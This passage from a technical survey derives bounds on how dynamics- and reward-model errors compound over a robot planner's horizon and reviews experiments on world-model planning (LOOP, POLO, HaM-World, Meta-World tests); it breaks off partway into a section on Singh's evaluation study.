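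$$e_{t+1} \;\le\; \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(\hat s_t,a_t) - f(\hat s_t,a_t)\rVert}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{\lVert f(\hat s_t,a_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\rVert}_{\text{old error, carried forward}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_F + L\,e_t .$$

The rollout starts from the true state, so $e_0 = 0$ and

$$e_t \le \varepsilon_F\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}).$$

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for latent states, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces the growth rate to a 2018 analysis by Kavosh Asadi, Dipendra Misra and Michael Littman.

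With $L = 1$ the errors add, so after 20 steps the state is off by at most $20\varepsilon_F$. With $L = 1.2$ that bound rises to $187\varepsilon_F$. With $L = 0.8$ each step shrinks the existing error by at least 20% before adding a new one, so the total never exceeds $5\varepsilon_F$.

The new error arises at the predicted state $\hat s_t$, so the model has to be accurate there too. This is hard to check because the log contains no transitions from states the robot never reached.

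### From state error to return error

Suppose the reward model is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$ on real states, and its output changes by at most $L_R$ for each unit of change in the state. At step $t$ it scores $\hat s_t$ instead of $s_t$, which adds an error of at most $L_R e_t$. Leaving out the terminal value for now, the predicted return differs from the true return by at most

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\varepsilon_R + L_R\,e_t\big).$$

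With $L = \gamma = 1$, this becomes

$$B = \varepsilon_R H + L_R\,\varepsilon_F\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The limit grows linearly with the horizon for reward errors and quadratically for dynamics errors.

The table uses $\varepsilon_R = 0.05$, $\varepsilon_F = 0.01$, $L_R = 1$ and no discounting.

| Horizon $H$ | Reward part | Dynamics part, $L = 0.8$ | Dynamics part, $L = 1$ | Dynamics part, $L = 1.2$ |
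|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 8.33 |

With $L = 1$, the reward part and the dynamics part are equal at a horizon of $H = 11$. At a horizon of 5, halving the reward error lowers the total from 0.35 to 0.225, while halving the dynamics error lowers it only to 0.30. At a horizon of 20, halving the dynamics error helps more, lowering the total from 2.9 to 1.95, compared with 2.4 for halving the reward error. With $L = 0.8$, the dynamics part stays below the reward part at every horizon.

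In general, the reward and dynamics parts of the error are equal at $H = 1 + 2\varepsilon_R/(L_R\varepsilon_F)$. This horizon depends on the product $L_R\varepsilon_F$, and neither factor means much alone. If an encoder doubled every number in its latent state, $\varepsilon_F$ would double and $L_R$ would halve, with no effect on any plan. This makes latent prediction errors hard to compare between world models.

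### Why regret can be twice the return error

The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return $G$, but the robot receives the true return $J$. If $\hat a$ is the chosen plan, $a^*$ is the truly best one, and no plan's predicted return is off by more than $B$, then

$$J(a^*) \le G(a^*) + B \le G(\hat a) + B \le J(\hat a) + 2B.$$

The first step allows for underrating the best plan, the second holds because the planner chose $\hat a$, and the third allows for overrating $\hat a$. With $H = 5$ and $L = 1$, $B$ is 0.35. A plan worth 3.0 and a plan worth 2.3 may therefore both have a predicted value of 2.65. A planner that picks the worse plan loses 0.70.

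Errors affect the planner's choice only if they differ between plans, and the full loss requires opposite errors on the two plans. A reward model that overrates every state by exactly 0.05 does not change which plan the planner chooses, because it raises every 20-step return by the same 1.0.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, prove a regret bound with the same split and the same factor of 2. Their models predict how networks of software agents, tools and skills change, so the work isn't about robots, but the argument carries over. Their reward part is

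$$2\varepsilon_R\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},$$

which approaches $2\varepsilon_R H$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The dynamics part grows faster than linearly with the horizon when the discount factor times the stretch factor exceeds 1. At a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, any stretch factor above about 1.01 is enough.

### The simulation lemma and LOOP's bound

When the next state is partly random, theorists usually compare probabilities instead of distances. The standard result is the *simulation lemma*, from work that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. One version uses *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real dynamics assign to any event. If it is at most $\varepsilon_m$ for every state and action, and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then a policy's predicted return over $H$ undiscounted steps is off by at most

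$$\varepsilon_R H + R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_m\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

We can imagine the predicted and real trajectories moving together, with a probability of at most $\varepsilon_m$ of separating at each step. The probability that they have separated by step $t$ is therefore at most $t\varepsilon_m$. After they separate, the bound uses the worst case for every reward, so it contains no $L$.

Such a bound gives little information about a robot whose motion is nearly deterministic. If a model always predicts that a block will stop 1 mm from where it actually stops, the total variation is 1, and the bound allows any error at all. A model that puts the block across the room has the same total variation.

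LOOP, the planner that Sikchi and colleagues built, adds a terminal value to a short rollout. Their Theorem 1 extends the probability argument to that setting. Compared with the best possible policy, the robot's total discounted loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_m\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t \;+\; \gamma^H H\,\varepsilon_m V_{\max} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} \;+\; \gamma^H\varepsilon_v\Big].$$

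- The first term covers rewards within the horizon that the planner predicts wrongly because the dynamics model has gone astray.
- The second covers the terminal value. After $H$ steps the planner may be valuing the wrong final state, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest value the value network can give.
- The third covers the search, which may return a plan whose predicted total falls short of the best by up to $\varepsilon_p$.
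- The fourth covers the value network's own error, at most $\varepsilon_v$ for any state. The factor $\gamma^H$ makes it count less when the horizon is longer.
- The 2 in front has the same origin as before. The division by $1-\gamma^H$ adds up the losses from plan after plan, each $H$ steps long.

A longer horizon therefore makes the planner rely less on the value network and more on the dynamics model. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 5$, $\varepsilon_m = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon_v = 0.5$, and the search is perfect.

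| Horizon $H$ | From model error | From value error | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 9.00 | 10.80 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 2.53 | 0.54 | 3.06 |
| 20 | 3.05 | 0.14 | 3.18 |

Of these horizons, 10 gives the lowest bound. But values here go no higher than 5, so even that bound allows the robot to lose more than half of the reward it could collect. These bounds are therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off than for predicting performance.

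The trade-off also depends on $V_{\max}$. If the value network can output values as high as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the return from earning the top reward forever, the two model terms add up to $2\gamma\varepsilon_m R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ at every horizon. In the example, the sum is 3.6 whether the plan has one step or twenty, so the bound gives no reason to choose a shorter horizon. Sikchi and colleagues compare their planner with a one-step policy that knows the true dynamics, which makes the model error appear to be a new drawback of planning further ahead.

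Theorem 1 assumes the planner knows the reward, since the same function $r$ appears in both the real and the learned problem. Repeating the proof with a reward model that is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$ adds $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound, whatever the horizon. The proof also assumes the robot executes all $H$ actions before planning again, which a robot using MPC wouldn't do.

An engineer cannot measure the worst error over all states and actions, so Sikchi and colleagues prove a second version that uses the average error on the logged data. This version adds terms for how far the planner's actions and the states it visits differ from those in the log. If the planner chooses actions unlike any in the log, those terms can be large even when the average error is tiny.

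### Why real errors differ from the bounds

Many physical systems shrink errors. In Lee's one-number system, an input $u$ changes the state $x$ to $ax+u$, so under a fixed list of inputs, each step multiplies an error in the state by $a$. With $a = 1.2$, this is the last column of the first table. If the planner rolls out the rule $u = -0.4x$, the next state is $0.8x$, which is the $L = 0.8$ column. The same robot can therefore be much easier to predict under a feedback controller than under fixed commands.

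Song and Cai's experiments show that a worst case factor can greatly overstate how much errors grow. They tested six kinds of model on seven kinds of simulated graph. When a graph connected every node to every other, their estimated stretch factor was about 225 per step, yet the median error did not grow between steps 4 and 32. Five of the six models had lower errors after 8 or 16 steps than after one. For one of them, the median squared error fell from 0.0018 after one step to 0.0002 after 16, then rose to 0.0003 after 48. When Song and Cai disturbed the state in graphs with fixed connections, the disturbance quickly died away. The simulated networks probably settled into states that were easy to predict, which a robot in the middle of a task may not do.

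The bounds also assume that all errors are in the same direction. If the reward errors in the first table were independent and equally likely to be $+0.05$ or $-0.05$, their sum over 20 steps would typically be about 0.22, far below the limit of 1.0. Independent dynamics errors of 0.01 in either direction would typically add about 0.5 instead of 1.9. Real errors are often less random, because a model that leaves out a load or underestimates friction makes the same error at every step, and a planner that compares thousands of candidates tends to choose one whose errors don't cancel.

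Contact breaks the assumption that a finite $L$ exists. Suppose the gripper's real path runs 1 mm to the side of the predicted one, so the gripper misses a corner of the block that the model predicted it would catch. The block stays put, 2 cm from its predicted position. The error has grown from 1 mm to 2 cm in one step, and a much smaller initial error could have had the same effect. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such sudden changes as one reason long rollouts are brittle in contact-heavy tasks. Contact can also remove errors. If the gripper pushes the block flat against the rail, the block ends up parallel to the rail even if the model had its earlier angle wrong.

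A single $\varepsilon_F$ hides where the model is wrong. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a maze with four rooms and a model that is perfect in three of them and useless in the fourth. A worst-case bound treats every route as though it went through the bad room. Their own bound, which also assumes a known reward, adds up the one-step errors a policy would meet along its real path:

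$$K\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb E\big[W(s_t)\big].$$

$W(s_t)$ measures how far the model's next states are from the real ones. Xiao and colleagues use *Wasserstein distance*, which is ordinary distance when motion is deterministic, so a 1 mm error counts as 1 mm. A route that avoids the bad room has a bound of zero. Stretching still enters the bound through $K$, the most that the estimated value can change per unit of state. When $L = \gamma = 1$, $K$ can grow in proportion to $H$, so the bound, which multiplies $K$ by a sum of $H$ errors, can again grow quadratically.

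Replanning limits how long an error can build up, because each new observation resets $e_0$ to roughly zero. Some error remains if the sensors or the encoder are slightly wrong. With $L = 1.2$, an initial error of 0.01 grows to 0.38 over 20 steps even if the dynamics model is perfect. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes this growth within a rollout from *closed-loop amplification*, in which a badly chosen action changes the robot's real state and so its next observation. Replanning interrupts growth within a rollout, but it can correct closed-loop amplification only if the robot can still recover. Once the gripper has wedged the block against the rail, for example, an accurate new observation may not help much.

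The clean split between linear and quadratic parts depends on the reward model being about as accurate on predicted states as on real ones. Suppose the true reward changes by at most 1 per unit of state, but the reward model's error starts at 0.05 and rises by 2 for each unit of difference between the predicted and real states. With $L = 1$ and $H = 20$, the quadratic part grows from 1.9 to 5.7, and two thirds of it comes from the reward model. *Towards Safe World Models* cites an analysis by Erik Talvitie which found that the values assigned to model-generated states affect how useful a learned dynamics model is.

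Joint training can have the opposite effect. TD-MPC's reward model can learn to output the correct reward for an incorrectly predicted state, and $\varepsilon_R + L_R e_t$ then overstates its error. The bound from Havens and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the reward error measured directly on rollouts. Its explicit dependence on $H$ is linear, but longer rollouts may also have larger errors at each step, and the formula doesn't specify how much larger.

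### Compounding error in robot models

In *Learning the Right Abstraction*, Zhang and Negrut (2026) trained dynamics models for an arm, a tracked vehicle and a four-wheeled off-road truck (a HMMWV). They gave each model recorded commands and compared its rollout with the output of Project Chrono, a detailed physics simulator. The table shows the position error as a percentage of the distance travelled.

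| Model | Length of rollout | Predictions in a row | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0.5 s | 25 | 0.3 |
| Arm | 2 s | 100 | 1.2 |
| Arm, without joint positions as input | 0.5 s | 25 | 3.1 |
| Arm, without joint positions as input | 2 s | 100 | 30 |
| Tracked vehicle | 5 s | 250 | 5.85 |
| HMMWV on rigid ground | 10 s | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| HMMWV on soft soil | 10 s | 1,000 | 5.4 |

An error that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, so the HMMWV results would be very unlikely if errors grew even that fast. The choice of state variables helps explain why they don't seem to. The truck's response doesn't depend on its position or heading, so Zhang and Negrut left both out of the learned state and calculated them from the predicted velocities. An error in position therefore never affects the model's next prediction.

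The arm is different because gravity, joint limits and motor forces all depend on its joint angles. Leaving the angles out of the model's input and calculating them from predicted velocities raised the error after 2 seconds from 1.2% to 30%. Even with the angles included, the percentage error quadrupled as the rollout became four times as long. If the arm moved at a steady rate, the distance it travelled also quadrupled, so the error in millimetres grew about sixteenfold, or roughly with the square of the rollout's length.

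One-step loss was a poor guide to rollout error. Removing the HMMWV model's code for the type of ground hardly changed the one-step loss but more than doubled the rollout error on flat ground. Zhang and Negrut also trained a separate model for each surface. On rigid ground, the specialised model had a lower one-step loss than the combined model but a slightly higher rollout error (3.8% against 3.7%). On soil, the combined model had the lower one-step loss (0.094 against 0.11) but the higher rollout error (5.4% against 4.2%). They therefore trained their models to predict one step ahead but chose which version to keep by its rollout error.

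Lower rollout error did not always lead to better control. The researchers trained driving policies inside the models and tested them in Chrono. On soil, the policy trained in the combined model had a median tracking error of 0.180 m, compared with 0.231 m for the policy trained in the soil model, even though the soil model's rollouts were more accurate. The policies were trained on different reference paths, so the dynamics models may not explain the whole difference.

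Zhang and Negrut avoided training on whole rollouts because the gradients become noisy. In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a latent dynamics model for a quadrotor drone on rollouts of 20 steps, or one second, and used it in an MPPI planner that looks 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Even over 0.75 seconds, a constant error of 0.1 m/s² in predicted acceleration puts the drone's predicted position off by about 3 cm. The position error grows to about 11 cm after 1.5 seconds because the acceleration error builds up first in the velocity and then in the position.

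Predicting latent states instead of physical ones does not by itself stop errors from compounding, although Rao and colleagues present it as a remedy. They attribute compounding error to feeding predicted physical states back into the model, but their own model does the same with its predicted latent states. Training on whole rollouts can help keep the later errors small.

Both groups calculated rewards or costs with formulas, so their experiments do not show how fast a learned reward model's errors grow along a rollout. Zhang and Negrut also measured their rollouts under recorded commands, so their figures may understate the errors that occur when a planner searches for the commands.

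## Whether a longer planning horizon amplifies reward errors

The reward term in the error bound for a single plan grows in proportion to the horizon. This alone may not be a reason to keep plans short, because the robot keeps acting after each plan ends, and a reward model whose errors lead to bad choices now will usually lead to bad choices later too. Starting with a case where the horizon has no effect makes its role in other cases easier to see.

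### When the horizon makes no difference

Suppose the dynamics model is exact, the search always finds the best plan, and only the reward model $\hat r$ is wrong. Let $\hat V^*(s)$ be the largest discounted total of learned rewards that the robot could collect from state $s$. With $f$ for the dynamics, it satisfies

$$\hat V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\, \hat V^*(f(s,a))\big].$$

Substituting this equation into itself $H-1$ times gives

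$$\hat V^*(s_0) = \max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^H\,\hat V^*(s_H)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the planner's objective with $\hat V^*$ as the terminal value. Planners with one-step and twenty-step horizons therefore both follow an optimal policy for the learned reward, and they choose the same action unless several actions tie.

If the reward model is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$ everywhere, the discounted total for any policy is off by at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. As with a single plan, the loss can be up to twice this error, or $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the planning horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_R = 0.05$, each total can be off by 5.0 and the loss can reach 10. The table divides the 5.0 between the planned steps and the terminal value.

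| Horizon $H$ | Error in the planned steps | Error in the terminal value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 4.85 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 4.09 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 3.17 | 1.83 | 5.0 |

Cutting the horizon from 20 steps to 3 would remove most of the reward error from the planned steps, but the same error would reappear in the terminal value.

### Where the terminal value comes from

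The argument requires a terminal value that is optimal for the learned reward, and real value networks are not. TD-MPC trains its value network on logged rewards, which in a simulator are correct. The value network makes mistakes of its own, but it doesn't copy those of the reward model. If it is off by at most $\varepsilon_V$, the error in a plan's score is at most

$$\varepsilon_R\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^H \varepsilon_V .$$

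This limit rises with the horizon when $\varepsilon_V$ is less than $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, and falls when it is greater. In the example, this threshold is 5.0. If the value network is off by at most 2, lengthening the horizon from 3 steps to 20 raises the limit from 2.09 to 2.55. If it is off by at most 8, the same change lowers the limit from 7.91 to 7.45. The limit changes because a longer horizon makes the score depend more on the reward model and less on the value network.

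UBP2 is closer to the case in the derivation because its value networks learn from predicted rewards. Planning fewer steps therefore won't keep the reward model's errors out of UBP2's scores.

### A false reward just out of reach

A single $\varepsilon_R$ for all states also hides how the reward error varies between them. The reward model is usually most accurate near the states in its training data, and longer plans can go further from those states. If a gripper can push a block 2.5 cm per step, five steps can move the block up to 12.5 cm and twenty steps up to 50 cm. On an open table, the block can then reach sixteen times the area. The largest reward error among the states the planner can reach can therefore grow with the horizon, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

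Suppose the block is 8 cm from its mark and the gripper can push it 1 cm closer per step, for a reward of 1 each time. The gripper could instead lift the block onto the raised rail, which takes six steps and has a true reward of zero. The reward model's training data included no blocks on the rail, and the model predicts a reward of 20 for the sixth step and zero for every other step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the plans score as follows.

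| Planner | Push towards the mark | Lift onto the rail |
|---|---|---|
| $H = 5$, no terminal value | 4.10 | 0 |
| $H = 6$, no terminal value | 4.69 | 11.81 |
| Any $H$, terminal value optimal for the learned reward | 5.70 | 11.81 |

Without a terminal value, adding one step to the planning horizon completely changes the robot's behaviour. A terminal value trained on logged rewards would give similar protection at $H = 5$, because the logged rewards don't include the false 20 points. With a terminal value that is optimal for the learned reward, the planner sends the robot towards the rail even at $H = 1$.

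The protection at $H = 5$ can also fail as the robot moves. If the first ordinary push brings the rail within five steps, lifting will score 13.1 when the robot replans, and the planner will choose it. A short horizon keeps a distant reward error out of the plan only while the robot's actual path stays more than $H$ steps from it.

### The case for short horizons

Nan Jiang and colleagues published the best-known argument for planning less far ahead in 2015. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) restates their result and extends it to robots that learn a series of related tasks. Here, the horizon is set by a discount factor instead of a number of imagined steps. The task has a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the planner may use a smaller $\gamma$, which gives less weight to distant rewards. The *effective planning horizon* is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor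 of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and 0.96 to 25.

For rewards between 0 and 1, some algebra turns the bound on the planner's loss into

$$\underbrace{(h_{\text{eval}} - h)}_{\text{ignoring the distant future}} + \underbrace{2x\,h(h-1)}_{\text{errors in the dynamics}} .$$

Here $x$ measures uncertainty about the dynamics and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples for each state and action. The first term favours a long horizon and the second a short one. If other quantities inside $x$ stay fixed, the bound is lowest at

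$$h = \frac12 + \frac{1}{4x}.$$

When $x = 0.01$, the best effective horizon is 25.5 steps, even if the task has a horizon of 100. Four times as much data halves $x$ and raises the best horizon to 50.5. Khetarpal and colleagues illustrate the effect on a small random problem with ten states and two actions. As the number of samples rose from 5 to 50, the planner's loss fell and the best discount factor rose.

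The planner in this theorem has the true reward and only estimates the dynamics, so the theorem gives no direct evidence about reward errors. Khetarpal and colleagues also assume known rewards, and remark that estimating them too would not change the implications of their main result. The same argument can be repeated with a reward model that is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$. Over an effective horizon of $h$ steps, this adds $2\varepsilon_R h$ to the bound. If the dynamics are exact, the bound becomes

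$$h_{\text{eval}} - (1 - 2\varepsilon_R)\,h ,$$

which gets smaller as $h$ grows whenever $\varepsilon_R$ is below 0.5. Since the rewards lie between 0 and 1, a model that always predicted 0.5 would meet that condition or come right up to it. Any reward model worth using therefore favours the longest available horizon, as far as this bound is concerned. With both kinds of error, the best horizon is

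$$h = \frac12 + \frac{1-2\varepsilon_R}{4x}.$$

For $x = 0.01$, a reward error of 0.05 shortens the horizon only from 25.5 to 23.0 steps. Doubling the dynamics error shortens it to about 13 steps.

These numbers show little more than the direction of each effect. At $x = 0.01$ with a perfect reward, even the best choice of $h$ leaves a bound of 87, when the largest possible return is 100. The calculation also uses the same $\varepsilon_R$ for every state, so it does not cover the case of the block on the rail.

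Tingwu Wang and colleagues called the practical version of this problem the *planning horizon dilemma* in a 2019 benchmark of model-based learning methods. A longer horizon lets the planner consider more of the future, but it also lets prediction errors build up and makes the search harder by adding more actions to choose. The search would be harder even if every learned model were perfect, so a drop in performance at long horizons is weak evidence about the reward model.

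### The case for long horizons

POLO, short for "plan online, learn offline", is the usual example on the other side. Kendall Lowrey and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Their planner used the true simulator and the true reward, and learned only the terminal value. Under those conditions, a value network that is off by at most $\varepsilon_V$ costs the robot at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H \varepsilon_V}{1-\gamma^H},$$

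which is also the value part of the bound that Sikchi and colleagues later proved for LOOP. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_V = 1$, the limit is 198 for one step, 65 for three and 9.0 for twenty. A longer plan corrects mistakes in the value network because it replaces more of the network's guess with rewards the planner has computed.

POLO has no reward error, but adding one is simple if $\varepsilon_V$ measures how far the value network is from $\hat V^*$, the optimal value for the learned reward. The loss is then at most

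$$\frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon_V}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

In the running example, the first part is 10 at every horizon, while the second falls from 65 to 9.0 as the horizon grows from 3 to 20. A longer horizon makes the robot pursue the learned reward more faithfully. This helps if the learned reward is roughly right, but it can be harmful if a poor value network was accidentally keeping the robot away from a false reward.

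Another approach, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues proposed in 2016, is to change a short-horizon planner's cost function. After each episode, their method computes a *hindsight plan*, a long plan made with what the robot learned during the episode. It then adjusts the cost function so that planning a few steps ahead produces similar actions. The planner gets some of the benefit of a long horizon without searching that far ahead.

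The adjusted cost is a deliberately inaccurate description of the task, because it rates each step partly by what will follow. Changing the horizon afterwards is therefore risky, because a planner that adds up many more steps can count the same consequences several times. A cost learned by matching demonstrations through a short-horizon planner could have the same problem. The cost that Das and colleagues learned for their Kuka arm depended on the planner's step size, and there is no obvious reason such a cost should be independent of the planner's horizon.

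### A perfect simulator with a five-step horizon

Many planners that score states by their distance from a goal have no other terminal value. A short horizon can make this score a much worse guide for choosing plans, because a planner whose predictions end partway through a necessary detour will reject the right plan.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested how much this matters on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks from Meta-World. Their planner used the cross-entropy method with 100 candidate action sequences and three rounds. It predicted the outcome of each candidate over five steps, scored the candidate by the closest it came to a target during those steps, then executed one step and planned again. The targets came from an expert's solution to the same episode, either five or twenty steps ahead of the robot's current position in that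 solution.

The most informative version used the simulator in place of the learned dynamics model, so every prediction was exact. The score was the true distance of the hand, gripper and objects from their target positions. The learned system used V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video encoder, and measured distance between latent states.

| Distance to the target | Success with the exact simulator | Success with the learned model |
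|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 92% | 76% |
| 20 steps | 41% | 40% |

Moving the target farther away cut the exact planner's success rate by more than half. When the same episodes were run with both targets, 165 succeeded only with the nearer one, and none succeeded only with the farther one. The predictions and measured distances were both correct, so the experiment isolates the mismatch between the rollout length and the distance to the target. It used no learned reward, so it does not show whether a reward model's error grows or shrinks with the horizon.

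The planner with exact prediction did 16 points better than the other when the target was nearby, but only about one point better when it was distant, because the score then provided so little guidance. The two planners also measured distance differently, so the gap doesn't come from prediction alone.

Alrasheed and colleagues studied why distant targets are so hard by comparing the best score among random candidate plans with the average score on one task. The best candidate was 40% closer to the target than the average when the target was five steps away, but only 3% closer when it was twenty steps away. Nearly all five-step plans end up about equally far from a distant target, so a small error in the score can change their ranking.

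A better dynamics model did not solve the problem. Trained on five-step rollouts, the learned system reliably distinguished an expert's next actions from random ones only for targets up to ten steps away, while the tasks took between 16 and 53 steps. Making the dynamics model 81 times larger improved its predictions but left that range unchanged. Training it on five-step rollouts instead of one-step rollouts extended the range from five steps to ten, and training on longer rollouts added nothing. Searching ten times as many candidates did not help on the three tasks where it was tested, with no successes in 60 attempts before or after.

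### Longer rollouts

The planner improved when its rollouts were long enough to reach the target. Alrasheed and colleagues first tested this offline, on four tasks with doors and drawers, by ranking the expert's actions against 100 random sequences, with the target twenty steps away. On average, 33% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's with a five-step rollout, 16% with a ten-step rollout, and none with a twenty-step rollout. For closing a drawer, the five-step rollout ranked about 75% of the random sequences above the expert's, which is worse than chance.

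Random sequences are easy to beat, though. When the alternatives were slightly altered versions of the expert's actions, between 2% and 25% of them still scored better than the originals at twenty steps, depending on the size of the alterations. A planner near the end of its search has to choose among plans about this similar.

The next table shows the results when the planner controlled the robot. Making a rollout four or six times as long multiplies the computation by the same factor, so the researchers also tested longer rollouts with fewer candidates to keep the total computation the same. The longer rollouts had twenty steps in the first two rows and thirty in the third.

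| Tasks and target | Five-step rollout | Longer rollout, same computation | Longer rollout, same number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, target 20 steps ahead, learned model | 16.9% | 29.4% | 36.9% |
| The same eight tasks, exact simulator | 3.8% | 46.3% | 55.0% |
| Sixteen tasks, image of the finished task, learned model | 30.3% | 46.6% | 51.6% |

The longer rollout helped in every row, even though the learned model had been trained on only five steps and its errors had more time to build up. The exact simulator gained more, probably in part because its predictions did not get less accurate with each step. With a five-step rollout, the exact simulator did worse than the learned model on the eight tasks. The difference in scores probably explains this, since better prediction cannot.

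Lengthening the rollouts also improved success more than adding feedback did. With an image of the finished task as the target, a robot that made no observations after the first succeeded in 23% of episodes using five-step rollouts. Observing and replanning after every step raised this to 30%, while extending the rollouts to thirty steps without new observations raised it to 36%. Doing both raised it to 52%.

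### Subgoals and a policy's proposals

Bringing the target closer helped more than extending the rollout. When the planner kept its five-step rollout but received subgoals five steps ahead, its success on the sixteen tasks rose from 30% to 76%. In an earlier test on four tasks, the same setup with an untrained dynamics model succeeded in less than 1% of episodes, so the subgoals were not enough on their own. But the subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode the robot was attempting, and a robot that had such a solution would have little need for a planner. Alrasheed and colleagues describe finding subgoals without an expert's solution as an open problem.

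They also used a policy, $\pi_0$, to propose actions. $\pi_0$ is a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, and they trained it further on the Meta-World tasks. At each step, it proposed eight action sequences, and they used the dynamics model to pick the one that came closest to a subgoal five steps ahead.

| Tasks | Policy alone | Policy with the dynamics model choosing |
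|---|---|---|
| Sixteen main tasks | 65% | 77% |
| Four variants of familiar tasks | 25% | 49% |
| Four tasks with new objects or movements | 2.5% | 6.2% |

On seven tasks where the policy had room to improve, the learned model achieved 82% of the exact simulator's gain, so prediction error mattered little over five steps with a nearby target. The gain was small on unfamiliar tasks because all eight proposals to choose from were poor. The selection method also used expert subgoals, so the 12-point gain on the main tasks partly reflects that extra information.

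These experiments give a strong reason to use a long rollout or a near target with a goal-distance planner, but not with every planner. A terminal value that estimates the remaining reward, or the remaining number of steps, can make up for much of what a short rollout misses. Sommer and Schilling's step estimates did this for LeWorldModel in the two-room task. However, Alrasheed and colleagues found that planning with scores learned from demonstrations controlled the robot no better than planning with latent distance, so training a score does not guarantee that it measures progress.

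### Return against horizon in a complete system

A system with a reward model and a terminal value has less to gain from a longer horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) describes such a system, which resembles TD-MPC2 but gives its latent state some of the structure of a mechanical system and adds a memory of past observations. It normally plans six steps ahead with the cross-entropy method. Its developers tested the effect of the horizon by changing only the number of planned steps in trained models for four simulated tasks.

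| Task | Return at $H = 6$ | Best return found | Return at $H = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up the pole | 58.9 | 63.6 at $H = 12$ | 61.7 |
| Cheetah, run | 184.4 | 196.2 at $H = 14$ | 168.1 |
| Finger, spin an object | 254.0 | 254.0 at $H = 6$ | 36.0 |
| Reacher, touch a target | 150.6 | 150.6 at $H = 6$ | 126.0 |

Planning twenty steps ahead lowered the return on three of the four tasks and took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The improvements at intermediate horizons are less certain, because each is about as large as the normal variation among the system's three training runs. The horizons in the third column are also the best of those tested, which makes the gains look larger. The drop on the finger task, from 254 to 36, is far too large to be due to chance.

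*HaM-World* attributes the losses to prediction errors that build up over longer plans. The experiment can't confirm this, because a longer horizon changed several things at once. The dynamics model predicted further ahead, the reward model scored more states, the value network had less influence, and 128 candidates had to cover a larger space of plans.

The size of the search is unlikely to explain why the finger task lost 86% of its return. A cheetah plan contains six motor commands per step and a finger plan contains two, yet the cheetah lost only 9%. Dynamics errors explain part of the finger's loss. Between 5 and 20 steps, the squared error in the latent state grew eightfold for the finger and five- to sixfold for the other tasks. That difference seems too small to fully explain why the finger lost so much more than the other tasks, which lost 16% or less.

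The reward function may have made prediction errors more harmful in the finger task. The standard version of this task gives a reward of 1 when the object spins faster than a set speed and 0 otherwise, so a small error in predicted speed near that threshold can switch the predicted reward between 0 and 1. The cheetah task doesn't have this problem because its reward rises gradually with running speed until the cheetah reaches a target speed. If this is the reason, the horizon and the shape of the reward function together made errors in the dynamics model more harmful. Running the planner with the exact simulator and the learned reward would have tested this explanation, but nobody did so.

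The same work tests how errors in the score affect decisions. From 600 simulator states, HaM-World and a version of TD-MPC2 each scored the same 64 action sequences. The developers then ran the sequences in the simulator to find the best one.

| Measure | HaM-World | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted reward | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Average return lost by the choice | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Picked the best sequence | 33% | 15% |

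The more accurate scorer made better choices, as the regret bound would suggest. But across the test, the correlation between reward error and lost return was only 0.47, so reward error accounted for about 22% of the variation in lost return. Even a small error can decide the choice when two candidates are close. The developers treat the error in predicted reward as separate from the dynamics error, but they measured it along imagined states, so it includes dynamics error too. They also measured it over only six steps.

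### More accurate predictions, worse planning

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, varied the accuracy of the dynamics model while keeping the planner's horizon fixed. Singh reproduced LeWorldModel on the two-room task and compared three trained models, two of Singh's own and the one released by LeWorldModel's developers. In the table, a one-step error of 1 means that a model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

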